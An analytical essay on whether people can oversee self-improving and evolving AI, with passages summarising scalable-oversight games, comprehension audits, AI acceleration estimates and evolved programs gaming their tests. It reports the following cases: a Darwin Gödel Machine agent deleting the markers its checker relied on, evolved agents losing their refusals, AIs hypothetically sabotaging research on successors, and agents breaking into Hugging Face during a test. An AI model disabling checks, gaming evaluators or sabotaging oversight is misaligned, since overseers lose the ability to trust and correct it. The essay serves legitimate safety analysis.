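Researchers can't yet test people against a system that exceeds them at everything, so they usually use a weak AI model in place of the people. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI ran the best-known early experiment of this kind in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), it tested whether a strong model could outperform a weaker one when trained on the weaker model's labels, which contained many mistakes. A strong model that copied the labels would do no better than the weak one, but one that inferred the intended task might do much better.

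Suppose W is the weak teacher's accuracy, S is the accuracy of the strong student after training on the teacher's labels, and C is the accuracy the same student reaches with correct labels. Then

performance gap recovered = (S − W)/(C − W).

If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75%, and the same student would have scored 90% if trained on correct labels, the training recovered 15 of a possible 30 points, or half the gap.

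GPT-4 outperformed a teacher at about the level of GPT-2, and came close to GPT-3.5's performance on language tasks when the training method reinforced its own confident answers. But on the task of predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, ordinary training closed only about a tenth of the gap between the teacher and a GPT-4 trained on correct labels. That is discouraging, because companies use such predictions to train chatbots. With a system that knew more than any person, nobody would have the correct labels, so nobody could calculate how much of the gap had been closed. The experiment was also limited to a teacher whose mistakes were unintentional and a student that had no incentive to hide anything.

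Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied the hostile case. They had AI models play games in which one side, Houdini, tries to defeat oversight and the other, the Guard, tries to stop it:

- In Mafia, five villagers (the Guards) try to identify the one hidden Mafia member among them.
- In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers over three rounds, and a judge who can't see the source text picks a winner. The debaters are the Houdinis and the judge is the Guard.
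- In Backdoor Code, Houdini alters a program so that it passes its ordinary tests but gives a wrong answer to one secret input. The Guard inspects the code for anything suspicious.
- In Wargames, an AI at a fictional company tries to escape over five simulated months while a monitor tries to prevent it. Another model narrates the events and decides whether the escape succeeded.

Engels and colleagues gave every model an Elo rating, the system used in chess, for each role. A Guard rated G beats a Houdini rated H with probability

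1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400)),

so a Guard 400 points behind wins one game in 11. They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, for which they used its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers.

They also modelled overseeing very capable systems in steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which, if all goes well, then oversees a still stronger one. Every step has to succeed. Suppose the final system is 800 points more capable than the first Guard, each point of general ability adds one point of skill at the game, and the rules favour the Guard by 400 points when both sides are equally capable. According to the formula, overseeing the final system directly has a 9% chance of success. The chance rises to 25% with two steps and 33% with four, but falls to 27% with eight, because smaller steps are safer but there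 are more chances to fail. If the rules favoured neither side, the chance of success would be about 1%, and extra steps wouldn't help.

The table gives the estimates for a Houdini 400 points more capable than the first Guard, with the best number of steps.

| Game | Estimated success of oversight | What happened as models became more capable |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% | Judges improved, while debaters stayed about the same |
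| Mafia | 13.5% | Both sides improved, villagers faster |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | Both sides improved, Houdinis faster |
| Wargames | 9.4% | Monitors improved, while Houdinis stayed about the same |

Debate has by far the best figure, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. The figures are low, and they fall further as the gap widens. But they come from lines fitted to the models' ratings, and the games are crude. Engels and colleagues told the models to be deceptive instead of training them to be, and many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person. The more capable Houdinis were more likely to write a backdoor that worked, but they were no better at hiding a working one. It would be a mistake to treat 10% as a forecast for a real laboratory.

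Their arithmetic on repeated oversight is more useful for self-evolving programs. If each round has the same probability p of a permanent loss of control, people have an even chance of still being in control after

ln(0.5)/ln(1 − p)

rounds. With a 10% risk per round, that is between six and seven rounds. If a program designed a successor every four months, people would reach even odds in a little over two years. With a 1% risk, it would take 23 years. An overseer who catches 99% of fatal problems may sound reliable, but not if the program keeps producing new ones.

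*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports a more encouraging experiment. Its method combines penalties from several weaker overseers and adjusts the system's caution as violations occur, aiming for a violation rate that the user chooses. With a target of 10%, the actual rate was 9.7% on a set of software repairs and 10.9% in text games that record unethical behaviour, so the weaker overseers did hold back a stronger, hostile agent. But the method's guarantee holds only if somebody can observe after each step whether a violation occurred, which the pessimists doubt. The method also controls a long-run average, so it is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

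### How volume can defeat oversight first

In all these experiments, the overseer at least looks at the work. Bodkin and colleagues argue that people will stop looking long before AI produces anything experts couldn't understand, because there will be too much work to check. Lermen's estimate of a trillion tokens a day described a possible future company. Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of the problem in public software projects, most of them from prominent AI developers.

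They compared the first quarter of 2024 with the second quarter of 2026. By the later quarter, the median regular contributor was submitting 183% more code. People other than the author still reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, but they wrote fewer than half as many comments per thousand lines. For changes that did show signs of AI use, comments per line fell to 36% of their earlier level. Multiplying the figures suggests that reviewers were writing slightly more comments in total than in 2024, on almost three times as much code. That calculation is rough because it combines a median with an average, but the pattern looks more like reviewers running out of time than becoming lazy.

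Fewer comments don't prove less understanding, since the code may have improved or automated reviewers may have dealt with the routine faults. Open-source projects also differ from work inside an AI company. But some people at AI companies also describe staff reading less of the code themselves. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher whom Bodkin and colleagues quote, wrote that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore", and a pseudonymous colleague said that staff had no real choice but to ask another copy of Astra to read what the first had produced.

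Monitoring a model's written reasoning would be quicker than inspecting everything it makes, but OpenAI has acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra became harder to monitor. This is evidence for the pessimistic view, and OpenAI had no commercial reason to volunteer it. It doesn't show that monitoring has failed or can't recover. But if monitoring weakens as models improve, it will be least reliable for the most advanced models, where oversight is most needed.

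Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which test the people instead of the product:

1. Independent auditors working inside the company choose a piece of research, such as a change to how it trains its models. They pick some at random and others because there are signs that nobody looked closely.
2. The auditors study the work before they tell the people responsible, who then get too little notice to learn it from scratch.
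3. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, those people explain how the work functions, why they made the main choices and how it could fail. They may use AI to find and display documents but not to answer questions.
4. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A failure stops the release or internal use of anything that depends on the work until somebody can explain it. A team that keeps failing loses its authority to release anything.

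At least one person on the team has to understand each important part of the system, but nobody has to understand all of it. Nobody has to explain why the trained model behaves as it does, either, since no researcher in the industry fully can.

A company wouldn't need many random audits to discover a widespread problem. If a share f of its projects would fail an audit, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. A 99% chance of finding one takes 17 audits if 25% of projects would fail, 90 if 5% would, and 459 if 1% would. Random audits are therefore a poor way to find a single dangerous change that nobody understood, but a better way to discover that a whole organization is losing track of its work.

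No company has tried the audits yet. Auditors would probably depend on the company's goodwill for access, and few people have the expertise to do the job. The audits are also an awkward fit for self-evolving programs, because an evolved circuit that engineers had formally verified but couldn't explain might fail. It would make sense to exempt such components and concentrate the audits on work such as training methods, where human judgment is the main protection.

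### How overseers lose their skill

People still make most of the important decisions in at least some AI research. *Atria Dawn* (2026), a report on building a language model with the help of AI agents, drew on 769 task records from 56 participants. The agents often proposed methods and carried out revisions, while people usually chose between the proposals and made the final decision. Yet the participants thought about a third of the completed tasks would have been infeasible without AI, given the same resources. They were approving work they couldn't have done themselves in the time available. That is reasonable if they could judge the work, but their ability to do so came partly from years of doing such work by hand.

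The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) summarize her point in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*: the more an automated system does, the less its operators practise and the less they know about what is going on. They are then least prepared to step in when the system fails and they are most needed.

Mitchell and colleagues think the same is happening to people who supervise AI agents. In their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents ask for permission so often that users stop reading what they approve. Experienced programmers assume that an agent will do what its plan describes, and that code is correct if it passes its tests. Some experimental evidence also points to a loss of skill. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which programmers learned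 to use an unfamiliar software library. Those who had AI help understood the library less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and on average they weren't significantly faster.

These findings mostly concern people who are learning or who use AI in ordinary work. They don't show that expert researchers inevitably lose the ability to supervise. Some skills can also disappear without harm. Few people can extract a square root by hand, but calculators are reliable and easy to check. Losing a skill matters when people must take over from a system that has failed, or notice a failure that no test covers. Mitchell and colleagues suggest ways to slow the loss, such as rotating supervisors, training them to recognize fatigue, and designing software that makes them stop and think at important moments. All of these slow the work, so a company racing its competitors will be tempted to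 drop them.

The damage could also spread to later models. Companies train models partly on human feedback, and Mitchell and colleagues warn of a loop in which careless approval becomes part of that training. A model might then learn to produce work that tired people accept. If that model helped build its successor, the people checking the successor would be less skilled and have a harder job.

### A test of the dispute

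Researchers could use OpenAI's unformalized manuscripts to test fairly cheaply whether people can oversee what they do not understand. Experts would judge a random sample of the proofs under a time limit, some with AI help and some without, and record how well they understood each argument. Researchers would then formalize the same proofs in Lean and count the errors the experts had missed. If the experts caught nearly all the errors even in arguments they couldn't fully follow, that would be good evidence that oversight can work without understanding. If they caught errors only in the arguments they understood, the pessimists would have the better case.

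In a test outside mathematics, the experimenters would have to plant flaws so that somebody knew the right answers. Engels and colleagues suggest training models to work against their overseers over time, which would be more realistic than telling them to play a part. The experimenters could hide the flaws in real AI research tasks and measure what share the overseers found as the gap in ability widened. If that share stayed almost constant across several generations of models, research could reasonably continue up to the largest gap tested. If it fell steadily, people would know roughly where their oversight stops working, and a halt before that point would be much easier to defend.

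The standard would have to be very high for flaws that could cause a permanent loss of control. If overseers caught all 3,000 flaws planted in a test, that would show with 95% confidence only that they miss fewer than about one in 1,000 flaws of the kinds testers had thought to plant.

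## Whether evolved programs keep the aims they were given

An evolving program may not keep the aims it was given, because selection preserves only what affects its score. If a program can score well without doing what its makers wanted, its descendants may keep scoring well after they have lost that aim. If every generation did keep the aims of the one before, people could examine the first version very carefully and then trust its descendants with much less oversight.

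### How an exploit spreads

Suppose half the variants in a population do their task and score 0.6. The other half exploit a flaw in the test and score 0.9. Each variant reproduces in proportion to its score. After one round, the exploiters' share is 0.9/(0.6 + 0.9), or 60%. Every round multiplies the ratio of exploiters to honest variants by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, so after n rounds the exploiters' share is

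1.5ⁿ/(1 + 1.5ⁿ).

After five rounds, the share of variants that do the task has fallen from 50% to 12%. The average score has risen from 0.75 to 0.87, so anyone who watched only the score would see steady progress.

Even if only one variant in 1,000 exploits the test at first, exploiters are in the majority after 18 rounds. A system that built only on its top scorer would adopt the exploit as soon as it appeared.

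The variants don't need to intend to cheat. The example assumes that a flaw exists and that exploiting it scores higher than doing the task, which isn't always true. For instance, it is hard for a program to pass AlphaEvolve's check for overlapping spheres without finding a real arrangement. The danger is greater when the score is only a proxy for what people want.

### Surprises from digital evolution

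Researchers who evolve simple programs ran into this problem long before LLMs existed. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of surprises, chosen from 90 submissions. In one, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures and scored them on how fast they moved. Some evolved into tall, rigid towers that reached high speeds by falling over instead of walking.

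Another team evolved repairs for faulty software. One program was supposed to sort lists, and the test checked whether the numbers in its output were in order. The winning repair made the program return an empty list, in which nothing is out of order. In a different case, the evolved program deleted the file of correct answers and then produced no output, which the test accepted as a match.

Charles Ofria wanted to stop self-copying programs from evolving to copy faster, so he tested each new program separately and removed any that was faster than its parent. Copying speeds levelled off, then began to rise again, because the test always used the same inputs and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them. Ofria varied the inputs, but the programs then evolved to use their faster methods only some of the time, at random, so some still passed. He solved the problem by tracking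 speeds along each line of descent and removing any program that copied faster than its ancestors.

Ofria's programs were far too simple to plan a deception. Selection alone produced behaviour that looked good in the test but changed outside it. The collection doesn't show how common such failures are, though, because Lehman and colleagues picked the best stories, and in some of them evolution did better than anyone expected.

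### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The same thing has happened in a system that rewrites its own code. The Darwin Gödel Machine takes part of its name from a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a program may rewrite itself only after proving that the change will help. Nobody can prove that for a real AI system. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with tests. Their system evolves coding agents, each of which consists of an LLM and the software that tells it how to work:

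1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few children, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. It adds the feature to its own code, which produces a child.
4. The system tests the child on 10 coding tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if its score is low.

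Keeping low scorers was useful, because the best agent's ancestors included two that scored worse than their parents. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or replacing whole files. Its descendants could edit individual lines and make several attempts at a problem before choosing the best. After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real faults in Python software. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. When the researchers had the original agent write every change, progress soon tapered off, so the agents' improvements to themselves mattered.

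The agents also improved on tests that had no influence on selection. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the original agent's score. When Zhang and colleagues gave it a newer LLM, it solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, against 19% for the original agent with the same LLM. The Polyglot agent's gain on SWE-bench was smaller, from 20% to 24.5%. These results are good evidence that the programs had become better at coding, which was the aim, and not just better at one test.

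A second experiment went less well. In long sessions, the LLM sometimes wrote out an imaginary command with imaginary results, and might report that a program had passed tests that were never run. Zhang and colleagues tried to evolve agents that didn't do this. Their software inserted markers into the log whenever an agent actually used a tool, so markers in the LLM's own text meant it was imitating a tool call. An agent could earn up to 2 points, by avoiding such imitations and then by actually using tools.

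One descendant scored 1.67 with methods that reduced the fault. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two changes in its line of descent, but the fault remained. It had removed the code that inserted the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the check could no longer detect the fault.

A comment in the new code reads "Use structured format instead of text markers", which is how an engineer might describe ordinary tidying. The researchers had hidden the checking functions from the agent. The change may therefore have been an accident that scored well, or the LLM may have guessed how the check worked. Selection would keep the change in either case. This kind of cheating was more frequent when agents could see the functions, so hiding them did help.

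This was one case in an isolated test environment, and the researchers caught it. They found no malicious behaviour in any agent. But the false fix scored higher than the real one, so a company that automatically used the highest-scoring version would have chosen the false one.

The design also limited what could go wrong because the agents couldn't change their LLM or the rules for choosing parents. Some of these limits are already being loosened. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), newer systems such as Hyperagents also let the program edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the performance of an agent's whole line of descendants, but neither change makes the evaluator more accurate.

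### Aims that nobody scores

A program can also lose an aim without exploiting anything. For example, if the score doesn't measure whether a program refuses harmful requests, selection doesn't favor programs that refuse them. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for such losses in agents that changed themselves by retraining their model, accumulating memories, making or collecting tools, or reorganizing their workflow.

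The workflow experiment is the closest to an evolving program. A search system started with a single step that generated an answer, then tried new arrangements for 20 rounds and scored them on ordinary programming problems. The winner generated three answers and chose the best. Nothing about it looked dangerous, but when Shao and colleagues gave it harmful requests, the final step tended to favour the most detailed answer. For example, it favoured a program that contacted an attacker's server over one that only printed a message.

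In the memory experiment, a coding agent worked through three rounds of SWE-bench and summarized the strategies that had helped. The table shows how both agents responded to requests for harmful code and what happened when the researchers added a short instruction to pay attention to safety or to treat memories only as references.

| Agent | Measure | Before | After evolving | With the added instruction |
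|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved workflow | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Evolved workflow | Produced harmful code | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |
| Accumulated memory | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Accumulated memory | Produced harmful code | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |

Models that trained on tasks they had invented also became gradually less safe, even when those tasks contained nothing harmful. A simulated customer-service agent changed much more suddenly. It behaved well for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it had learned to associate refunds with good ratings, and its behaviour collapsed. People who test an agent at intervals might notice a gradual decline in time but miss a sudden one.

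The results for tools are weaker evidence that agents lose their aims. Across eight leading models, 65.5% of trials ended with an agent using a tool unsafely, usually because the tool had a security flaw or the agent had skipped a check. Agents also accepted most of the malicious software they were offered. These are serious weaknesses, but the experiments didn't compare the agents with earlier versions of themselves, so the agents may have been just as careless at the start.

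Shao and colleagues used 2025 models, and newer ones may retain their training better. Some of the settings were also artificial. In one test, the researchers wrote 40 histories in which a harmful shortcut had earned good feedback. Models given these histories repeated the shortcut about 72% of the time, and they never took it without them. The test shows how easily models can pick up a harmful shortcut from good feedback, but not how often such shortcuts would earn good feedback in real use. The most worrying result is in the table's memory rows, because that agent refused almost everything at first and changed after a few rounds of ordinary work.

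### Control against creativity

A better evaluator might prevent some of these failures, but it may also make the search less useful. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, call this a tension between control and creativity. They distinguish three things that can come apart:

- The ideal objective is what the experimenter really wants, which normally includes not causing harm.
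- The explicit incentives are what the search actually rewards.
- The agent incentives are what the resulting agents pursue.

Biological evolution rewards survival and reproduction, but humans pursue food and sex. These pursuits led to reproduction more reliably before people had contraceptives and an oversupply of food. In an ordinary search, the experimenter can at least try to write the ideal objective into the score. An open-ended search rewards something indirect, such as novelty, in the hope that something valuable will emerge. This leaves more room for differences between what the experimenter wants, what the search rewards and what the evolved programs pursue.

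Ecoffet and colleagues compare two societies that want to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share everything, while in the other, an agency controls what they study and whom they tell. The open society will probably invent more, including new weapons, while the controlled one is safer but may never get the technology. Ecoffet and colleagues don't claim to know the best arrangement in between. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adds that constraints that work early on may stop working as an open-ended system changes, so people have to keep updating them.

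Ecoffet and colleagues also point out, more hopefully, that much of what people value, such as justice and creativity, exists because humans stopped pursuing reproduction above everything else. An evolved AI might likewise outgrow a crude score and arrive at something better. This is possible, but AI developers are in the position of evolution in this comparison. By the standard of reproduction, a person who chooses not to have children is a failure. Similarly, people might not approve of what an AI chose after outgrowing the aims they gave it.

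Clune, who co-founded Recursive, co-wrote this paper, the anecdotes and the Darwin Gödel Machine paper. He wants the research to continue, but some of the best evidence of the danger comes from his own work.

### Whether competition favours selfish systems

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, applied the argument to whole economies in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). It goes roughly like this:

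1. AI systems differ from one another, developers build new ones from successful old ones, and some designs spread more than others. These are the conditions for natural selection.
2. Companies and armed forces compete, so they will favour systems that get results with little supervision.
3. Systems that deceive people, gain power or avoid being shut down will sometimes get better results or last longer.
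4. Designs with these traits will therefore spread, and people could lose control once the systems are more intelligent than they are.

Hendrycks calls such systems selfish in the biologist's sense, meaning that their behaviour helps their own kind spread at the expense of others. A system can be selfish in this sense without having feelings or a desire to survive.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich object in *The Selfish Machine?* that this looks more like domestication than evolution in the wild. Dog breeders can choose to breed the friendly dogs. AI developers can likewise select for obedience, and customers don't want a system that works against them. Boudry and Friederich agree that AI would be dangerous if it reproduced without human supervision.

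This is a strong objection to step 3, because competition rewards selfishness only if selfishness helps a system spread. But breeders can select only for traits they can observe. They can notice when a dog bites, but Ofria's programs behaved differently when he tested them. OpenAI presumably wanted obedient agents too, yet some of its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. Whether AI evolves like a dog or like a wild animal therefore depends on how well its developers can observe the traits they are selecting for. Hendrycks himself doesn't think the outcome is inevitable, and he recommends designing AI systems' motives carefully, restricting what they can do and building institutions that reward cooperation.

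### Whether an AI would refuse to build its successor

If selection did produce AI systems that protected their own interests, they might not want to improve themselves. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Salib (2024) argues that a stronger successor would threaten an AI for the same reasons that a stronger AI threatens people. The successor might have different goals and would be better at pursuing them.

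Giving the successor the same objective wouldn't solve the problem, because an AI may learn a goal that merely accompanied success in training. Salib cites a program that had to collect keys and open chests. In training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it went on collecting keys it couldn't use. An AI that had learned to value one way of making paper clips could build a successor that valued another, and the two would compete for metal.

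Salib thinks that recognizing this danger is easier than improving an AI, and that improving an AI is easier than aligning it. If so, the first systems able to improve themselves would already recognize the danger but not yet know how to avoid it. He predicts that progress would pause at roughly human ability if the AI systems could decide. They might cooperate to sabotage human research on stronger models.

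Salib acknowledges that his argument doesn't cover programs that improve because an evaluator selects them. He accepts that "pure external selection pressures" might improve an AI but expects them to be less reliable than deliberate research. He also excludes tools that help people improve AI but aren't aware of their own goals, although he considers them a serious danger. Selection now looks more reliable than it did in 2024 because the Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its SWE-bench score.

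That system is a mixed case, because an LLM chooses what to change and test results determine how likely the resulting agent is to have descendants. An agent could in principle refuse to edit itself, but it would then have no descendants, and the next generation would come entirely from agents that were willing. Selection would therefore remove the reluctance that Salib is counting on, unless every agent refused or the agents controlled the archive.

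Even if his argument did apply, it would not be reassuring about aims, because it assumes that successors tend not to share their predecessors' goals. An AI that solved this problem would pass on its own aims, which might already differ from the ones people gave it.

### Keeping the evaluator independent

A more practical reply is to improve the evaluator and add independent checks. In the earlier example, suppose an auditor catches a share c of the exploiters each round and gives them a score of zero. The exploiters' average score is then 0.9(1 − c), which is lower than the honest variants' 0.6 if c is more than a third, so an auditor could stop the exploiters taking over even while missing most of them.

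This works only if every exploiter is equally easy to catch. If a few use a method that the auditor never detects, they keep their full score of 0.9 and spread as before. The audit then selects for exploits it can't detect, as Ofria's first two tests did. He eventually succeeded because he kept changing the test and could measure the trait he cared about, copying speed, in the environment where the programs actually ran.

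Lo and Zhao show why such outside feedback may be slow. In their model, a population recovers from a faulty evaluator only because it also contains a second lineage that behaved correctly from the start and gradually outgrows the one selected by the faulty evaluator. If the correct probability is 0.6 and the evaluator's target is 0.5, their formula implies that the population's shortfall eventually halves about every 17 generations. With a target of 0.59, halving takes about 1,700 generations. A small error does little harm in each generation but can last a very long time. If the same faulty evaluator had selected every lineage, no correct one would be left to take over.

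The program must therefore be unable to alter its evaluator, and at least one test must play no part in selection. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving a self-improving system a part it can't modify, which could evaluate the rest and halt it. They also suggest adding safety to the score, in line with Clune's hope of using these methods to make AI safer. Scoring safety would help with aims that people can measure, such as refusing harmful requests, but a test loses some of its value as an independent check once programs evolve to pass it.

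Researchers could test how well evolved programs keep their aims by scoring every generation with two evaluators. The first would choose the parents of the next generation. The second, which would have no effect on that choice, would measure the intended skill in a different way and record traits the first ignored, such as whether the program accepts correction. If the two sets of results stayed close over hundreds of generations, with many more variants per round, people would have good reason to trust the descendants of a program they had checked. If the results drifted apart, researchers could see from the record how many rounds can pass before someone needs to check again. The Darwin Gödel Machine's transfer tests were a small version of this experiment, but they covered only 80 rounds and only coding skill.

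## How fast the loop runs and how much warning it would give

How often people need to check an evolving program depends partly on how quickly each generation replaces the last. Suppose a legislature needs 18 months to pass a law and set up an agency to enforce it. If AI capability doubles every year, AI systems will be about 2.8 times as capable when the agency opens as when the debate began. If capability doubles every three months, they will be 64 times as capable.

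The speed of the loop determines when people have to decide whether the research should continue and how much evidence they will have, though it doesn't settle what they should decide. If the loop is slow, they can wait until programs are close to outstripping human understanding and examine them before deciding. A fast loop means deciding well before that point, when people know much less about what they are allowing or forbidding.

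### When improvement speeds itself up

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when the explosion that Good expected would happen. They start from a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones, in which progress depends on research effort and on how much people have already discovered. Let A be the level of technology (here, the capability of AI) and L the amount of research effort. Progress per year is then

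L^λ × A^(1−β).

λ is the return to research effort, so doubling the effort multiplies progress by 2^λ. β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Dividing by A gives the growth rate, L^λ/A^β. If β is above zero and the number of researchers stays the same, growth slows down as A rises.

Now suppose AI does all the research, so that research effort rises in proportion to capability. A takes the place of L, and the growth rate becomes

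A^(λ−β).

Growth speeds itself up if λ is greater than β. If λ is smaller, growth slows down even though AI is doing all the work. If the two are equal, capability doubles at regular intervals, as in Lermen's simple equation. (The exponent called β in the extended version of that equation corresponds to 1 + λ − β here.)

Each doubling of capability multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before if λ − β is 0.2, and 15% more if it is −0.2. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

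| | λ − β = 0.2 | λ − β = 0 | λ − β = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 10.4 months | 12 months | 13.8 months |
| Fifth doubling | 6.9 months | 12 months | 20.9 months |
| Tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 12 months | 41.8 months |
| All ten doublings | 5.8 years | 10 years | 20.2 years |

Early on, the three cases look similar. With an exponent of 0.2, the first ten doublings take almost six years, but the next ten take less than a year and a half. If nothing slowed this growth, capability would become infinite after 7.7 years, which is how Cunningham and colleagues define an intelligence explosion.

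Something would interrupt this growth, because λ and β don't stay constant. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to produce "growth spurts", which end when the parts of the work it is good at can't be improved any further. A kernel that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, for example, can only get twice as fast. Progress also stalls when AI improves one necessary process and not another, just as no improvement to AlphaEvolve's kernel could have saved more than a twentieth of Gemini's training time. But a spurt could still take programs beyond human understanding before it ended.

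### How strong the feedback is now

AI methods have improved very quickly so far. The computing power needed to match GPT-2's accuracy at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, halving about every nine months. But companies also put far more into research during that time. Estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues show that staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and the total stock of AI chips grew even faster. In industries from farming to semiconductors, economists have found that steady progress requires ever more research effort.

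To find out whether AI could take over from those growing inputs, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities:

1. how much better methods become when research effort increases
2. how much research effort increases when AI becomes more capable
3. how much more capable AI becomes when methods improve

If the product is greater than 1, progress accelerates without extra staff or computing power. For that to happen, each additional point on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests into one score, would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Since coding agents appeared, the actual figure has been around 9%, about three-fifths of that threshold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining, but that the feedback is getting stronger and could cross the threshold soon.

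The paper calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, based on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers. AI companies have better data, and the paper asks them to publish how quickly their methods are improving, how they divide research spending between people and different uses of computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. It found no public data on how much computing power companies spend on running AI models for research.

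The threshold also concerns only the abilities that help improve AI. Models might improve much faster at optimizing code, where a computer can check the answer, than at tasks such as running a business. This is only partly reassuring for self-evolving programs, because even this narrow acceleration would change the programs faster than people could study them.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The best outside evidence of how fast the loop runs inside a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. METR received free use of Anthropic's models but no payment, though Salvaggio describes the report as commissioned.

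The team compared benchmark scores across generations of models, then searched records of computing power, staffing, spending and code, along with about 15 interviews, for the cause of any change. Its data included unreleased models, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three that finished training between July and October. These newer models don't fit the view that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. Someone who looked only at released models could argue for that view, as Mowshowitz (thezvi) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

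METR's main measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. The estimates vary a good deal with the method.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on its own index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other companies' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

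The 1.4 figure complicates the headline finding. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, in which case part of the apparent acceleration would not be real. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) still considers the finding significant because METR saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. METR has little confidence on that point, since its view of the possible obstacles changed several times as it received more detailed information.

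METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) did not cause the change. It guesses, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, while other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. An 80% share could mean a modest improvement from AI or a dramatic one, depending on how much the pace rose. AI would have added 0.24 if the pace rose from 1 to 1.3, 0.8 if it rose to 2, and 1.6 if it rose to 3.

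Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, though there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. In informal polls, those using the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR gave these polls very little weight because people answered with little effort and an individual's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company. In a May survey of AI use, METR (2026) had also explained that reported speed can exceed real value when people take on extra tasks that AI does quickly but that weren't worth doing before.

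The benchmarks are also limited to tasks that software or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warns the acceleration may not extend to "messy" tasks that are harder to define. But METR may also have underestimated the acceleration. In a text reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR mentions evidence that some growth rates have risen further and that the index has sometimes lagged behind models' effects in the real world. METR also explains that a marked acceleration would have been surprising beforehand, because research usually has diminishing returns. It reached its conclusion despite that expectation, which is a modest reason to trust the conclusion.

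Readers need such reasons because they can't check the evidence Anthropic redacted, which was a majority of what METR had found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that they make METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which he also called the information "commercially sensitive" and promised Anthropic's own analysis in the coming weeks.

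His worry about competitors is reasonable, since a list of the methods that doubled Anthropic's pace would be very useful to anyone trying to catch up. But it justifies keeping the evidence only from the public. A government agency could read the full report, about 100 pages, confidentially, and Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic.

### How Anthropic's own figures compare

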